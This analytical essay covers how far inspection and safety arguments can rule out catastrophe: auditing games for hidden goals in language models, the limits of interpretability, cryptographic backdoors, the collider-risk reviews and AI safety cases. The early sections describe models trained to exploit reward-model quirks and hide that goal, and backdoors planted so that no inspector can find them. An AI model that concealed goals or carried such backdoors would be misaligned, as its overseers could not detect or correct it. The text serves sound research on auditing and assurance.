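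Researchers can estimate d by hiding something in a model and asking others to find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) did this at Anthropic in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They first trained a language model on invented documents about 52 supposed quirks of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. One quirk was a preference for recipes with chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of these quirks. It also exploited others that the training had not rewarded, which suggested it had acquired a general goal of pleasing reward models. The researchers also trained it not to reveal this goal.

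Four teams who knew none of this investigated the model. Three had access to its weights and training data, and all three discovered the goal. They used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and prompts designed to make the model reveal the goal. The fourth could only send the model messages and did not discover the goal.

Three successes out of four is promising, but gives only a rough idea of d. The successful teams had the training data as well as the weights, so the game does not show how well they would have done by looking only inside the model. The goal also came from documents that described it fairly openly, and there might be no such documents to find for a hidden goal that developed during ordinary training.

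*AuditBench* (2026) extends the idea to 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as secret loyalty to a country. An AI agent investigates each model with different sets of tools. Tools for looking inside the models sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that only sent the models varied prompts. It also found hidden behaviour more easily when researchers had planted it by training the model on documents than when they had used examples of the behaviour. This suggests that the three teams in the earlier game had a relatively easy target.

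Developers have started to report such inspections in system cards, the documents that describe a model's tests when it is released. The 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 included the experiment in which suppressing the model's recognition of tests made it misbehave more often. For the Claude Mythos Preview card, published in April 2026, Anthropic examined some incidents in which early versions had broken rules, and found that features linked to concealment were active even where the model's written reasoning left its intentions unclear. In both cases the researchers found something that behaviour alone would not have revealed, but neither result is evidence that the models had no other problems.

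There is also some doubt about whether the features represent what their labels describe. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested sparse autoencoders and similar tools on five small language models. In one example, the most active features for a sentence about growing a pathogen concern pathogens, so an inspector would block the request. After a small change of wording, the most active features concern workplace culture, and the inspector would let it through.

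The researchers measured the overlap between the 20 most active features before and after such changes, on a scale from 0 to 1. Averaged over a model's layers, the overlap was between 0.37 and 0.79 after they replaced one word with a synonym, and between 0.13 and 0.54 after a language model rephrased the sentence. Some of the instability comes from the models themselves, since one of them changed its prediction of the next word in 21% of the one-word tests. Ladner and Althoff also used formal verification to prove an upper limit on how far a tool's description of a layer can differ from what the layer does. They reduced this limit by about 90% for one tool by retraining it for that purpose. But they could still prove for only two or three of the top 20 features that the feature would stay in the top 20 whichever synonym was used, and their method does not yet scale to a whole language model.

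### The dispute over interpretability

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that developers cannot tell from behaviour alone whether a model is deceptive, because a deceptive model would behave well when it mattered. Seeing inside the model would give them independent evidence, as a brain scan gives a doctor evidence beyond the patient's own account. Amodei set Anthropic the goal of being able to reliably detect most problems in its models by 2027, and described a race between interpretability research and the growing power of AI.

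Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, predicts in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that the field will produce useful tools but not highly reliable ones. Current methods leave part of a model's activity unexplained, and researchers can't rule out deception in that part. They also don't clearly know what deception would look like inside a model much more capable than today's. Nanda doesn't think behavioural tests are reliable enough either, and recommends using interpretability as one of several layers of protection. Nanda's team has since moved from trying to explain networks completely to working on methods that help with specific practical problems.

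The two disagree about how quickly the tools will improve, but they are closer on what a clean inspection could prove. Amodei's goal is to detect most problems. If inspection detected 90% of them, a model with a 10% chance of having a hidden goal would still have a 1.1% chance after passing. That reduction in risk would be valuable, but nobody would accept a 1.1% chance of catastrophe in an airliner. To rule out a hidden goal, researchers would need to explain the whole network. The unexplained remainder that worries Nanda is also what undermines the compact proofs.

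The evidence so far favours Nanda's view on reliability. Researchers designed the faults in the auditing games to be findable in principle, and the auditors still miss some of them. However, the games support Amodei's point that access to a model's internals and training data can reveal things that conversation with the model does not.

### Backdoors that no inspector can find

For some networks, cryptography limits what any inspection can achieve. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a network for approving loans. The company plants a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key change the network's decision by slightly altering an application. The researchers prove that the company can do this without the bank being able to tell.

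Their first method works on any model and uses digital signatures. A digital signature is a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The company adds a signature checker to the model. If the least important digits of an application, such as the last digits of the loan amount, contain a valid signature, the model approves the loan. The bank can send the model as many applications as it likes, but without the key it has practically no chance of finding even one on which the altered and original models differ. But the bank might notice the checker if it examined the model's weights.

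The second method also defeats that inspection, but only for simpler kinds of network. Some learning methods begin by combining the inputs with random numbers. The company draws these numbers from a slightly different distribution, which conceals the key, and then trains the network honestly on the bank's own data. Even with all the weights and training data, no efficient program can distinguish the result from an honestly trained network. The researchers prove this for a method called Random Fourier Features, and give a similar construction for networks with one hidden layer.

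This also limits formal verification. In a network with such a backdoor, every input is a tiny change away from a wrong answer, so a sound verifier can never certify the network as robust. If an efficient sound verifier could certify the honest networks, it could distinguish them from the backdoored ones, which the proof shows is impossible. So no such verifier can certify even honest networks trained in this way, except in a negligible fraction of cases.

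All of these results depend on unproved assumptions that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve. The first method needs only a secure signature scheme. If attackers broke one scheme, the company could switch to another. The result for Random Fourier Features depends on a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors being hard. That assumption in turn rests on the difficulty of problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

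In November 2026, Anthropic released a much faster quantum algorithm for some lattice problems. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains that the algorithm applies to lattices with a special algebraic structure. Anthropic reported no better attack on unstructured lattices, or on either kind with an ordinary computer. Continuous Learning With Errors belongs with the unstructured kind, so the guarantee for Random Fourier Features still holds. Existing signature schemes also remain unbroken, and Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, states that there is no practical attack even on the standard schemes that use structured lattices.

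The construction for networks with one hidden layer assumes that a faint pattern hidden in random data is hard to find, and the lattice results don't directly affect that assumption. But any such assumption deserves only limited trust. Also in 2026, OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used conjecture about how long certain logic problems take to solve. CIRG notes that this has led to new attacks on structured lattices.

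The theorems concern a dishonest trainer who holds a key and deliberately hides it. They do not show that ordinary training produces undetectable flaws, or cover the deep networks behind today's language models. But they rule out any general claim that a careful enough inspector with full access to a network could find everything wrong with it. A bank in this position would have to control the training instead, for example by supplying the random numbers itself and demanding proof that the company had used them.

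Attackers who can influence a model only through its training data have less power. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker who adds examples labelled according to a secret rule that decides which inputs trigger the backdoor. If the model can learn the rule from those labels, anyone with as many labelled examples can learn it by running the same training. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the backdoor does not work, because the model cannot learn the rule.

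Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The attacker's success and the defender's rose together when the secret was a single position in the text, and both did no better than chance when it was a complex random key. But the defender in this proof already has examples of inputs that set off the backdoor. An inspector trying to rule out a backdoor usually has none, and Kaneko's result does not provide a way to find the first one.

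## The chance that the safety argument itself is wrong

Even a cryptographic proof depends on assumptions that may turn out to be false, and so does any calculation that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord and colleagues point out that such a figure holds only if the calculation is sound. People who have to decide whether to go ahead need the overall chance, which includes the cases where somebody has made a mistake. If X is the catastrophe and A is the claim that the argument is sound, then

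P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

P(X|A) is the probability of X if A is true, and it is usually the only one of these quantities that a safety report gives.

Suppose a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader finds the argument very solid but allows a one in 1,000 chance that it contains a serious flaw. Even with such a flaw, the reader thinks a catastrophe would be unlikely, with a chance of one in 1,000. The possibility that the argument is sound contributes about one in a billion to the overall chance of catastrophe, and the possibility that it is flawed contributes 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. The total is therefore just over one in a million, about 1,000 times the reported figure. Lowering the reported figure to one in a trillion would hardly change the total.

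The correction matters only when the reported chance is very small and the stakes are high. If the reported chance is 10%, the same one in 1,000 chance of a flaw leaves the corrected chance between 9.99% and 10.09%. For an extra one in a million chance of a house fire, the stakes are too low to need study.

### Errors of theory, model and calculation

Ord and colleagues divide the ways an argument can fail into three. The theory is the general background knowledge, the model applies it to the case, and the calculation works out the answer. For the chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth, the theory might be Newton's mechanics. The model would specify which bodies to include and their positions, speeds and masses. The argument is sound only if theory (T), model (M) and calculation (C) are all good enough for the purpose:

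P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C)

If someone is 99.9% sure of the theory, 99% sure of the model and 99% sure of the calculation, the chance that at least one of the three is wrong is about 2%. The NRC's categories of uncertainty cover a model's numbers, form and omissions, but not mistakes in the calculation.

Lord Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth is an example of a failed theory. Kelvin calculated from the Earth's loss of heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old, less than a hundredth of its real age. He did not allow for heat from radioactivity, which nobody had yet discovered. Leaving it out today would be an error in the model rather than the theory. Ord and colleagues use the Castle Bravo nuclear test as an example of a failed model. Their examples of failed calculations include a NASA spacecraft lost at Mars in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another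 expected metric ones.

Mistakes in calculation are common even when people have good reason to be careful. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in about 1–2% of cases, and a check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found errors in roughly 11% of the statistical results. Ord and colleagues think one mistake in 1,000 simple calculations is a reasonable guess for risk assessments.

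### The strangelet estimate

Particle physicists have had to make such assessments for their own experiments. In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together at almost the speed of light. Some people feared that it might create a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter that contains "strange" quarks as well as the two kinds found in ordinary nuclei. A negatively charged strangelet would attract nuclei and might absorb them, growing until it consumed the Earth.

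*Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, by the laboratory's reviewers Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, listed four conditions for a strange-matter disaster. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, very small lumps of it would have to last long enough to do harm, the collisions would have to be able to make those lumps, and the lumps would have to be negatively charged. Experts considered each condition unlikely.

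The reviewers also used the cosmic-ray argument, which compares an experiment with collisions that already happen in nature. Cosmic rays are fast particles from space, including iron nuclei and other nuclei. Iron nuclei have struck iron on the Moon's surface about 10²⁸ times, whereas RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years. The Moon has survived these collisions, so dangerous strangelets must be very rare or impossible.

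Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, pointed out a gap in this argument. When a cosmic ray hits the Moon, anything it creates keeps moving at nearly the speed of light, and a strangelet would probably break up before it stopped. RHIC's beams collide head-on, so they could leave a strangelet almost at rest.

They therefore looked at cosmic rays that collide with each other in space, because a few of these collisions are also nearly head-on. They estimated how many there have been. They assumed that any resulting strangelets would slow down in the thin gas between the stars, end up in newly forming stars, and destroy them in supernova-like explosions. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy every 1,000 years, so the chance of a dangerous strangelet must be below about 10⁻¹⁹ per collision, or two in a billion per year of running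 RHIC.

Ord and colleagues count around 30 steps in the estimate that the risk from RHIC is at most two in a billion. If each step had just a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times that limit. An error in one step would leave the limit without support, though it would not mean that RHIC was dangerous.

In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, the physicist Adrian Kent (2000) pointed out that strangelets might decay after anything from a millionth of a second to a million years. Almost all of those created in space would then disappear before they reached a star, but one created at RHIC could still destroy the Earth. Kent argued that anyone who claims a risk is below a certain number must be confident that the chance of each assumption being wrong is also below that number. A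 limit of two in a billion therefore requires extraordinary confidence in every assumption.

Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, also objected to the conclusion the physicists drew from their figures. Dar and colleagues had written that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. But their limit of two in a billion per year allows for an average of one dangerous strangelet over that time, which means a 63% chance of at least one. Over the planned ten years, the limit multiplied by a world population of six billion gives 120 expected deaths. Kent doubted that anyone would have authorised an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people.

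The Brookhaven reviewers had made a similar mistake. The first version of their review described a limit of about one in 10,000 on the chance of destroying the Earth as "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent's criticism, they withdrew that description, reduced the limit to one in 100,000 (60,000 expected deaths), and declined to say what level of risk would be acceptable. They also conceded that sufficiently unlikely assumptions about strangelets would make the limits from the Moon and the stars irrelevant. The revised review relies mainly on theoretical reasons to think that RHIC cannot make dangerous strangelets. As far as Kent knew, nobody at Brookhaven sought a new authorisation based on this different case.

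Kent's own paper gave one of the reviewers' limits as twice its true value, and the mistake remained until a reader queried it more than a decade later. The mistake did not affect Kent's conclusions.

### What our own survival can show

In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) found a different flaw, five years after RHIC began running. People can only observe that their own planet has survived, because otherwise nobody would be there to look. The Earth's long history would therefore seem equally reassuring whether such catastrophes were common or rare.

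The flaw is most serious for vacuum decay, another feared disaster. Empty space might not be in its most stable state, and a violent enough collision might set off a change that spreads at the speed of light and destroys everything it reaches. The Brookhaven reviewers relied on a 1983 calculation by the physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees, who found that about 10⁴⁷ comparable natural collisions had taken place close enough to have affected us by now. None had triggered the change, but the reviewers could not have observed any other result, because they would not have existed if one had.

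Tegmark and Bostrom avoided the problem by using evidence that does not depend on our survival. For strangelets and black holes, they pointed to the survival of other planets and very old stars, whose destruction need not have harmed us. For vacuum decay, they used when the Earth formed, about nine billion years after the Big Bang. If the decay kept destroying large regions of space, most surviving observers would live on planets that had formed earlier. They concluded that such natural catastrophes strike a given planet less than once in a billion years. The Brookhaven review suggested that nature would trigger them at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators would, which puts the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion per year.

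Kent replied in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* that this correction contained a fundamental error. An asteroid or a strangelet can destroy a planet only once the planet exists, so the planet's formation date is not evidence of how often such things happen. This is right, but it has less force against the extended version of the paper, which uses the formation date only for vacuum decay, which would also destroy the regions where later planets would have formed. Kent's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that on the Brookhaven reviewers' most cautious assumptions, natural events are only ten times as frequent as those in accelerators, and the limit rises to one in ten billion.

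### Three arguments about black holes

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, raised the question of whether a collider could create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson, 2017) describes how the answer kept changing. In 1999, physicists gave an assurance that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001, two teams showed that the LHC might, if space has extra dimensions. In 2003, a CERN group concluded that any such black hole would evaporate at once through Hawking radiation, a process that theory predicts but nobody has observed. In 2004, a pioneer of that theory questioned it.

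CERN then commissioned new work. In *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, Giddings and Mangano (2008) gave three arguments, each designed to hold even if the earlier ones fail.

They first gave reasons to believe the black holes would evaporate. Physicists have derived Hawking radiation in several different ways. More generally, in quantum mechanics a heavy object decays into lighter ones unless some law forbids it, and no known law would prevent these black holes from decaying. The black holes should last about 10⁻²⁷ seconds.

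Next, Giddings and Mangano supposed that black holes do not evaporate. Most would start with an electric charge, because the particles that form them are charged. Cosmic rays would also make charged black holes, and their charge would slow them enough to stop inside the Earth or, if they were heavier, the Sun. The Earth and the Sun have survived for billions of years, so charged black holes must be harmless. Only black holes that lose their charge but do not evaporate could be dangerous. Giddings and Mangano know of no consistent theory that allows this, since losing charge and evaporating depend on similar quantum principles.

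Finally, Giddings and Mangano supposed that the LHC does make neutral black holes that persist. Those made by cosmic rays would pass through the Earth and the Sun, so the survival of these bodies would not show that the LHC is safe. Slower ones from the LHC might stay in the Earth and grow. In the theories that allow the LHC to make black holes, gravity is unusually strong at short distances, and a black hole's growth rate depends mainly on the distance at which gravity returns to normal. If this is less than about 20 nanometres, the black hole would take longer to consume the Earth than the Sun will last. If it is more than about 1.5 nanometres, black holes from cosmic rays would already have destroyed white dwarfs, which are burnt-out stars dense enough to stop them, yet astronomers know of white dwarfs more than a billion years old. The two ranges overlap, so together they cover every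 case. Where the physics was uncertain, Giddings and Mangano assumed the fastest possible growth in the Earth and the slowest in the stars.

The official safety review, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), also concluded that there was no danger. The astrophysicist Rainer Plaga disagreed in *On the potential catastrophic risk from metastable quantum-black holes* (2008). According to Johnson, Giddings and Mangano answered some but not all of Plaga's arguments before the LHC started. The analysis also has to be repeated for more powerful machines. Sokolov and Pshirkov did this for a proposed collider with about seven times the LHC's energy in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production* (2016).

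### How much independent arguments help

Suppose each of three arguments has a one in 100 chance of being wrong. If they are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is one in a million. Now suppose they share an assumption that has a one in 1,000 chance of being false, and that they all fail if it is:

chance that all three fail = 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.01³ ≈ 0.001

The shared assumption makes total failure about 1,000 times more likely. Adding a fourth argument that depends on the same assumption would make almost no difference.

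Kent raises this problem for RHIC. The limits from the Moon and stars also depend on theory about how strangelets form, move and break up, so they are not fully separate from the theoretical case against strangelets. One mistake about strangelets could make both fail.

The black-hole arguments share some assumptions too, but in one case this makes them more reliable together. If the quantum principles behind evaporation are wrong, black holes probably can't lose their charge either, and the argument about charged black holes applies. Both arguments would fail only if black holes could lose their charge but not evaporate. The white-dwarf argument provides further support because it depends on how gravity and matter behave at distances much larger than the black hole, where physicists have tested their theories well. However, the arguments about charge and white dwarfs both assume that cosmic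 rays make the same kinds of black hole as the LHC. The same two people also assessed the strength of all three arguments, and one of them worked at CERN.

Repeated reviews by similar people may also be less independent than they seem. In 2007 one of the LHC's magnet units, built by the American laboratory Fermilab, failed explosively during a test because its designers had missed what Fermilab's director called "some very simple balance of forces". Four engineering reviews had missed it too. If each review had independently had a 10% chance of overlooking the error, all four would have done so only once in 10,000 times. The reviewers more likely shared a blind spot.

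Ord and colleagues recommend having separate people repeat the calculations. They also recommend having a "red team" argue that the danger is real while a "blue team" tries to assess it objectively. A critic who wants to find a flaw is less likely to accept an assumption just because everyone in the field does. Kent wrote the 2000 paper as a devil's advocate for the same reason.

### Three objections

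One objection to Ord and colleagues is that an error in the argument could just as easily mean that the risk is lower than reported. They reply that when the reported chance is one in a billion, the true chance can be only slightly lower but could be much higher. This is convincing if the reported figure is a best estimate. But the RHIC figures were upper limits, and Kent stresses that they are compatible with a true risk of zero. Allowing for error raises the upper limit that people can justify, but does not show that the risk is higher than physicists believe.

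Another objection is that the reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove with complete certainty that even dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that nobody has a plausible account of how it could, so *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to cause the disaster, and the two risks cancel out. Some of the LHC's defenders made a version of this objection. Johnson quotes the physicist Nima Arkani-Hamed as saying there was a minuscule probability that the LHC "might make dragons that might eat us up". Johnson calls this a straw man, because the critics had described a specific way the LHC might make a black hole.

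The reply works for pencils and dragons, but the dispute then becomes what counts as a plausible mechanism. Vacuum decay and killer strangelets are more plausible than dragons but less established than known hazards. For a collider, the risks of acting and not acting may also partly cancel, since, as Kent acknowledges, its discoveries might one day save many lives.

The third objection is that Ord and colleagues' own argument might be wrong. They accept this and work out what would follow. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are mistaken and people should take the report's one in a billion at face value. The overall chance is then

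0.9 × one in a billion + 0.1 × one in a million ≈ one in 10 million

which is still about 100 times the reported figure. The calculation is correct, but it works because the largest estimate dominates any average of this kind. Someone with no good evidence could claim that the chance of disaster is one in 1,000, and a listener who gave this claim only 1% credence would have to raise their own estimate to at least one in 100,000. The formula therefore can't replace a judgement about which worries deserve any credence at all.

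### How often confident claims fail

There is some evidence about P(not A). Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They treat this as a minimum rate of serious flaws because many flawed papers are never retracted. But they add that physics may be less prone to error.

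Past measurements of physical constants give a more direct test. Physicists publish a value with an error bar, an estimate of how far off it is likely to be, and later measurements show whether the error bar was wide enough. Henrion and Fischhoff (2012), in *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants*, first published in 1986, made this comparison for constants such as the speed of light. If error bars are accurate and errors follow the standard bell curve, a new result should differ from the old one by more than 2.3 times the stated error only about 2% of the time. Jeng's *A selected history of expectation bias in physics* reports that, with one exception, Henrion and Fischhoff found that physicists had systematically made their error bars too small.

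The exception was a measurement whose answer the experimenters knew in advance. They were comparing two versions of the ohm, the unit of electrical resistance, and the ratio should have been exactly one. Given their stated errors, there was only a one in 200 chance that their results would be as close to one as they were. They seem to have somehow steered their work towards the expected answer. The same thing could happen in a safety review. Johnson quotes John Ellis, a CERN physicist who worked on the LHC review, as calling such reviews "a foregone conclusion", because the cosmic-ray argument always settles the matter.

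Later, larger studies found the same overconfidence. Bailey (*Not Normal*, 2016) examined 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities in medicine, physics and other fields. If errors followed a bell curve, two results would differ by more than five times their stated uncertainty in fewer than one in a million comparisons. Such disagreements were in fact up to 100,000 times as common, or as many as about one in 20 comparisons. Researchers in medicine judged their uncertainties about as well as physicists did.

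*Hubble tensions* (2022), an analysis of 163 measurements of the universe's expansion rate, gives two reasons for the overconfidence before about 2000. Astronomers usually estimated their errors instead of comparing independent methods, and they tended to ignore errors that affected all their data in the same way. They then began to use several independent methods and to state the remaining errors separately.

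People outside science do no better. According to CCSP (2008), a draft report from the US Climate Change Science Program, people in experiments gave ranges that should have missed the true answer 2% of the time but missed it anywhere from 5% to 50% of the time. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, analysed more than 60,000 judgements by national security officials from over 40 countries and found that the officials were overwhelmingly overconfident.

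This evidence is a good reason to distrust very small probabilities that come from a bell curve, but it is a less exact guide to how often safety arguments fail. An error bar can be three times too small without affecting an argument that has a millionfold margin. Giddings and Mangano also used worst-case values, whereas someone measuring the speed of light aims for the most accurate value. But even worst-case values don't protect an argument from a false assumption that nobody has noticed.

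### The hardest term to estimate

There is no comparable record for P(X|not A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, yet it can change the answer more than any other term in the formula. The table uses a reported chance of catastrophe of one in a billion, a one in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a population of 6.5 billion.

| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Overall chance | Expected deaths |
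|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | about 1 in 10,000 | 650,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million | 6,500 |
| 1 in a million | about 1 in 500 million | 13 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion | 6.5 |

Ord and colleagues apply this to the LHC. As an illustration, they suppose that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths and that the safety argument has a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed. The chance of disaster given a flaw would then have to be below 0.15%. They say that few people would claim to have much idea of this number, and that putting it below 0.15% without a substantive argument would be overly bold.

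They are right to ask for an argument, but a flawed argument can easily have a true conclusion. Kent's case holds despite the doubled figure. Ord and colleagues were probably wrong to blame Castle Bravo on lithium-7, but their formula is still correct. When an argument fails, people are left with whatever reasons they had before anyone made it. Jaffe and colleagues make this point about RHIC. The loopholes in the limits from the Moon and stars do not make dangerous strangelets more likely, and the four unlikely conditions still have to be met.

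Suppose each of those conditions independently has a one in ten chance of being true. The chance of a dangerous strangelet would then be one in 10,000, well below 0.15%. But the one in ten is a guess, the conditions may not be independent, and the calculation is itself another safety argument that could be wrong. Any reason for thinking that P(X|not A) is low has this problem. People can keep adding arguments until the remaining doubt seems small enough, but at some point they have to rely on a judgement they can't support with further calculation.

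Scientists assessing a risk may be tempted to invent a probability. In an interview published in 1959, the physicist Arthur Compton reportedly said that he would have stopped the first atomic bomb test if the chance of it igniting the atmosphere and causing a global catastrophe had been more than three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Kent found no such figure in the Los Alamos analysis, which argued from physical principles that the reaction could not sustain itself. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, suggested that Compton had made the number up.

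An AI developer faces the same difficulty with less theory to rely on. Buhl and colleagues sketched a safety case for an AI model in which the target is a yearly chance of major catastrophe below one in ten million. If a reviewer thinks there is a 1% chance that the testers missed a dangerous capability, the yearly chance of catastrophe with that capability present would have to be below one in 100,000 to meet that target. The reviewer could not get that figure from the tests, because it applies to the case where the tests were wrong.

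## How safety cases treat gaps in understanding

A reviewer can't calculate the probability that the tests missed something, but can ask the developer to show where the safety case assumes they missed nothing. For this reason, safety engineers now usually build a safety case in small, separate steps, using claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement about the system or its surroundings. Evidence is a test result, measurement or other observation. An argument explains why the evidence supports a claim, or why several smaller claims add up to a larger one.

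Suppose an engineer supports the claim that a pressure vessel will not burst with three smaller claims, that it will not burst from excess gas, from corrosion or from a vehicle hitting it. All three could be true and the vessel could still burst for another reason. The argument therefore also needs a claim that the list of hazards is complete. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) call this a side-claim in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*. The side-claim must also cover combinations of hazards, such as excess gas in a corroded vessel.

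Everything unknown about the system's hazards falls under that side-claim. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest supporting it with evidence that a team diligently applied a well-accepted method of hazard analysis. Such evidence bears directly on how well the team searched, but only indirectly on what it missed.

Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method for writing and checking safety cases, requires every step to be deductive, meaning that if the smaller claims and the side-claim are true, the larger claim must be true. If those claims only make the larger one likely, Bloomfield and Rushby hold that the step is either a fallacy or missing a claim. The rule makes a gap in understanding explicit as a claim that reviewers can challenge, but it doesn't close the gap. They designed the method for conventional systems, and they say that justified confidence requires near-complete understanding of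 how the system works and what its hazards are.

There is also a gap between what a test measures and what the developer wants to conclude from it. For ordinary software, engineers might find that their tests exercised every part of the code and conclude that it contains no unreachable sections. An established theory of testing connects the two. For a language model, the developer might find that it failed 48 of 50 hacking tasks and want to conclude that it could not help a competent criminal. No comparable theory connects these, so the developer has to argue for the connection each time.

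### Defeaters and residual doubts

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to a template for arguing that an AI model poses no unacceptable risk of cyberattack. It expands one part of the template into a hypothetical example, in which the developer claims that, if criminals use the model for a new type of attack, it will take at most seven days to detect the attack and take the model offline. The developer argues that monitoring will detect the attack within one day, staff will revise the safety case within five more, and the company will shut the model down within one more. The side-claim is that these steps follow each other without delay.

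A defeater is a reason to doubt some part of a safety case. A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false, such as a past attack that nobody noticed for months. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence itself, such as detection figures coming from a firm that sells the monitoring. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think that the evidence, even if sound, doesn't support the claim. For example, the developer might have rehearsed the shutdown successfully, but executives could hesitate to carry out a real one that costs the company money.

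Until somebody resolves a defeater, the claim it affects counts as unsupported, and so does every claim above it, including the top one. The developer can refute the defeater with further evidence, or accept that it is right and change the system or the argument. Any minor doubt that remains is a residual doubt. The developer must assess its risk, and somebody must openly accept that risk.

A safety case is finished when it is indefeasible, meaning that people have answered all credible doubts thoroughly enough to be confident that no remaining doubt would change the decision. This standard is demanding, and it gives reviewers a better reason to stop than running out of time. But it depends on what people find credible. For example, Boeing's engineers had no credible doubt that metal strips would stop cracks in the fuselage, but the strips failed to do so on the Aloha aircraft.

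The standard therefore depends on how thoroughly people search for doubts, and those who write a case for their own system have a motive not to search very hard. Barrett and colleagues recommend assigning other people to find flaws, first inside the company and then outside it. They compare this to a trial, in which the biases of prosecution and defence partly cancel out. In one of their examples, outside reviewers of a missile defence system discovered that it could launch by accident. A participant attributed the discovery partly to the reviewers having no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe.

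A long list of answered objections can also make a safety case look better tested than it is. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns of such objections, or "confidence-inflating" defeaters, and recommends recording the reasons and assumptions behind every dismissal so that a later reviewer can reopen the question if an assumption stops being true.

### The arithmetic of confidence

Even an argument without open defeaters leaves some uncertainty about each claim. Bloomfield and Rushby originally proposed two ways to combine these uncertainties. If the claims are independent,

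confidence in the larger claim = product of the confidences in everything it rests on

The more cautious sum-of-doubts method also works when the claims are linked. Doubt is one minus confidence, and

doubt in the larger claim ≤ sum of the doubts in everything it rests on

For illustration, Barrett and colleagues assumed 60% confidence that monitoring would detect the attack in time, 90% that staff would revise the safety case in time, and 80% that the shutdown would happen in time. Multiplying these gives 43%. The doubts of 40%, 10% and 20% add up to 70%, which leaves a confidence of at least 30%. Including the example's four side-claims, each with its own doubt, reduces the product to about 20%. The doubts then add up to more than 100%, so the lower limit on confidence is zero.

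They next asked how confident the developer would have to be in each of the seven components to be 95% confident in the whole. If all seven have the same confidence p, then

p⁷ = 0.95, so p ≈ 0.9927

7 × (1 − p) = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.9929

Either way, the answer is about 99.3%. That much confidence is hard to justify for a claim like "executives will shut the model down within a day", and the example is a small part of a full case. With 100 components at 99.3% each, the probabilities multiply to about 50%.

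Barrett and colleagues tried getting the starting figures from a language model, GPT-4o mini, which played a panel of 50 experts who revised their estimates over several rounds. The panel judged seven of eight defeaters in the original template to be between 62% and 73% likely to hold. Across ten repetitions, the estimates typically varied by only four to seven percentage points, so the procedure is repeatable, which human panels often are not. But 50 copies of one model would probably make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that their estimates are right.

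The product and sum-of-doubts methods also penalise thoroughness. A developer who replaces one vague claim with five explicit ones adds five places for doubt, and the calculated confidence usually falls. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, no longer recommend either method for general use. Their new method depends on why the argument has several claims:

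| Relation between the claims | Calculation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The conclusion needs every one of them | Multiply the confidences | Detection, revision and shutdown within seven days |
| They are independent checks of the same thing | Multiply the doubts | Doubts of 5% and 10% leave a doubt of 0.5% |
| They cover separate parts of the risk | Average the confidences, weighted by each part's share of the risk | 90%, 95% and 80%, for parts with 60%, 30% and 10% of the risk, give 90.5% |

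They then multiply the result by the confidence in the side-claim, which can have odd effects. In the table's second example, confidence is 99.5%, but it drops to just under 90% if the developer is only 90% sure that the checks are independent and sufficient. That is less than the 95% from the better check alone. The new method also doesn't raise confidence in the seven-day claim, because Bloomfield and Rushby still consider multiplication correct for that kind of argument.

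### Whether the numbers mean anything

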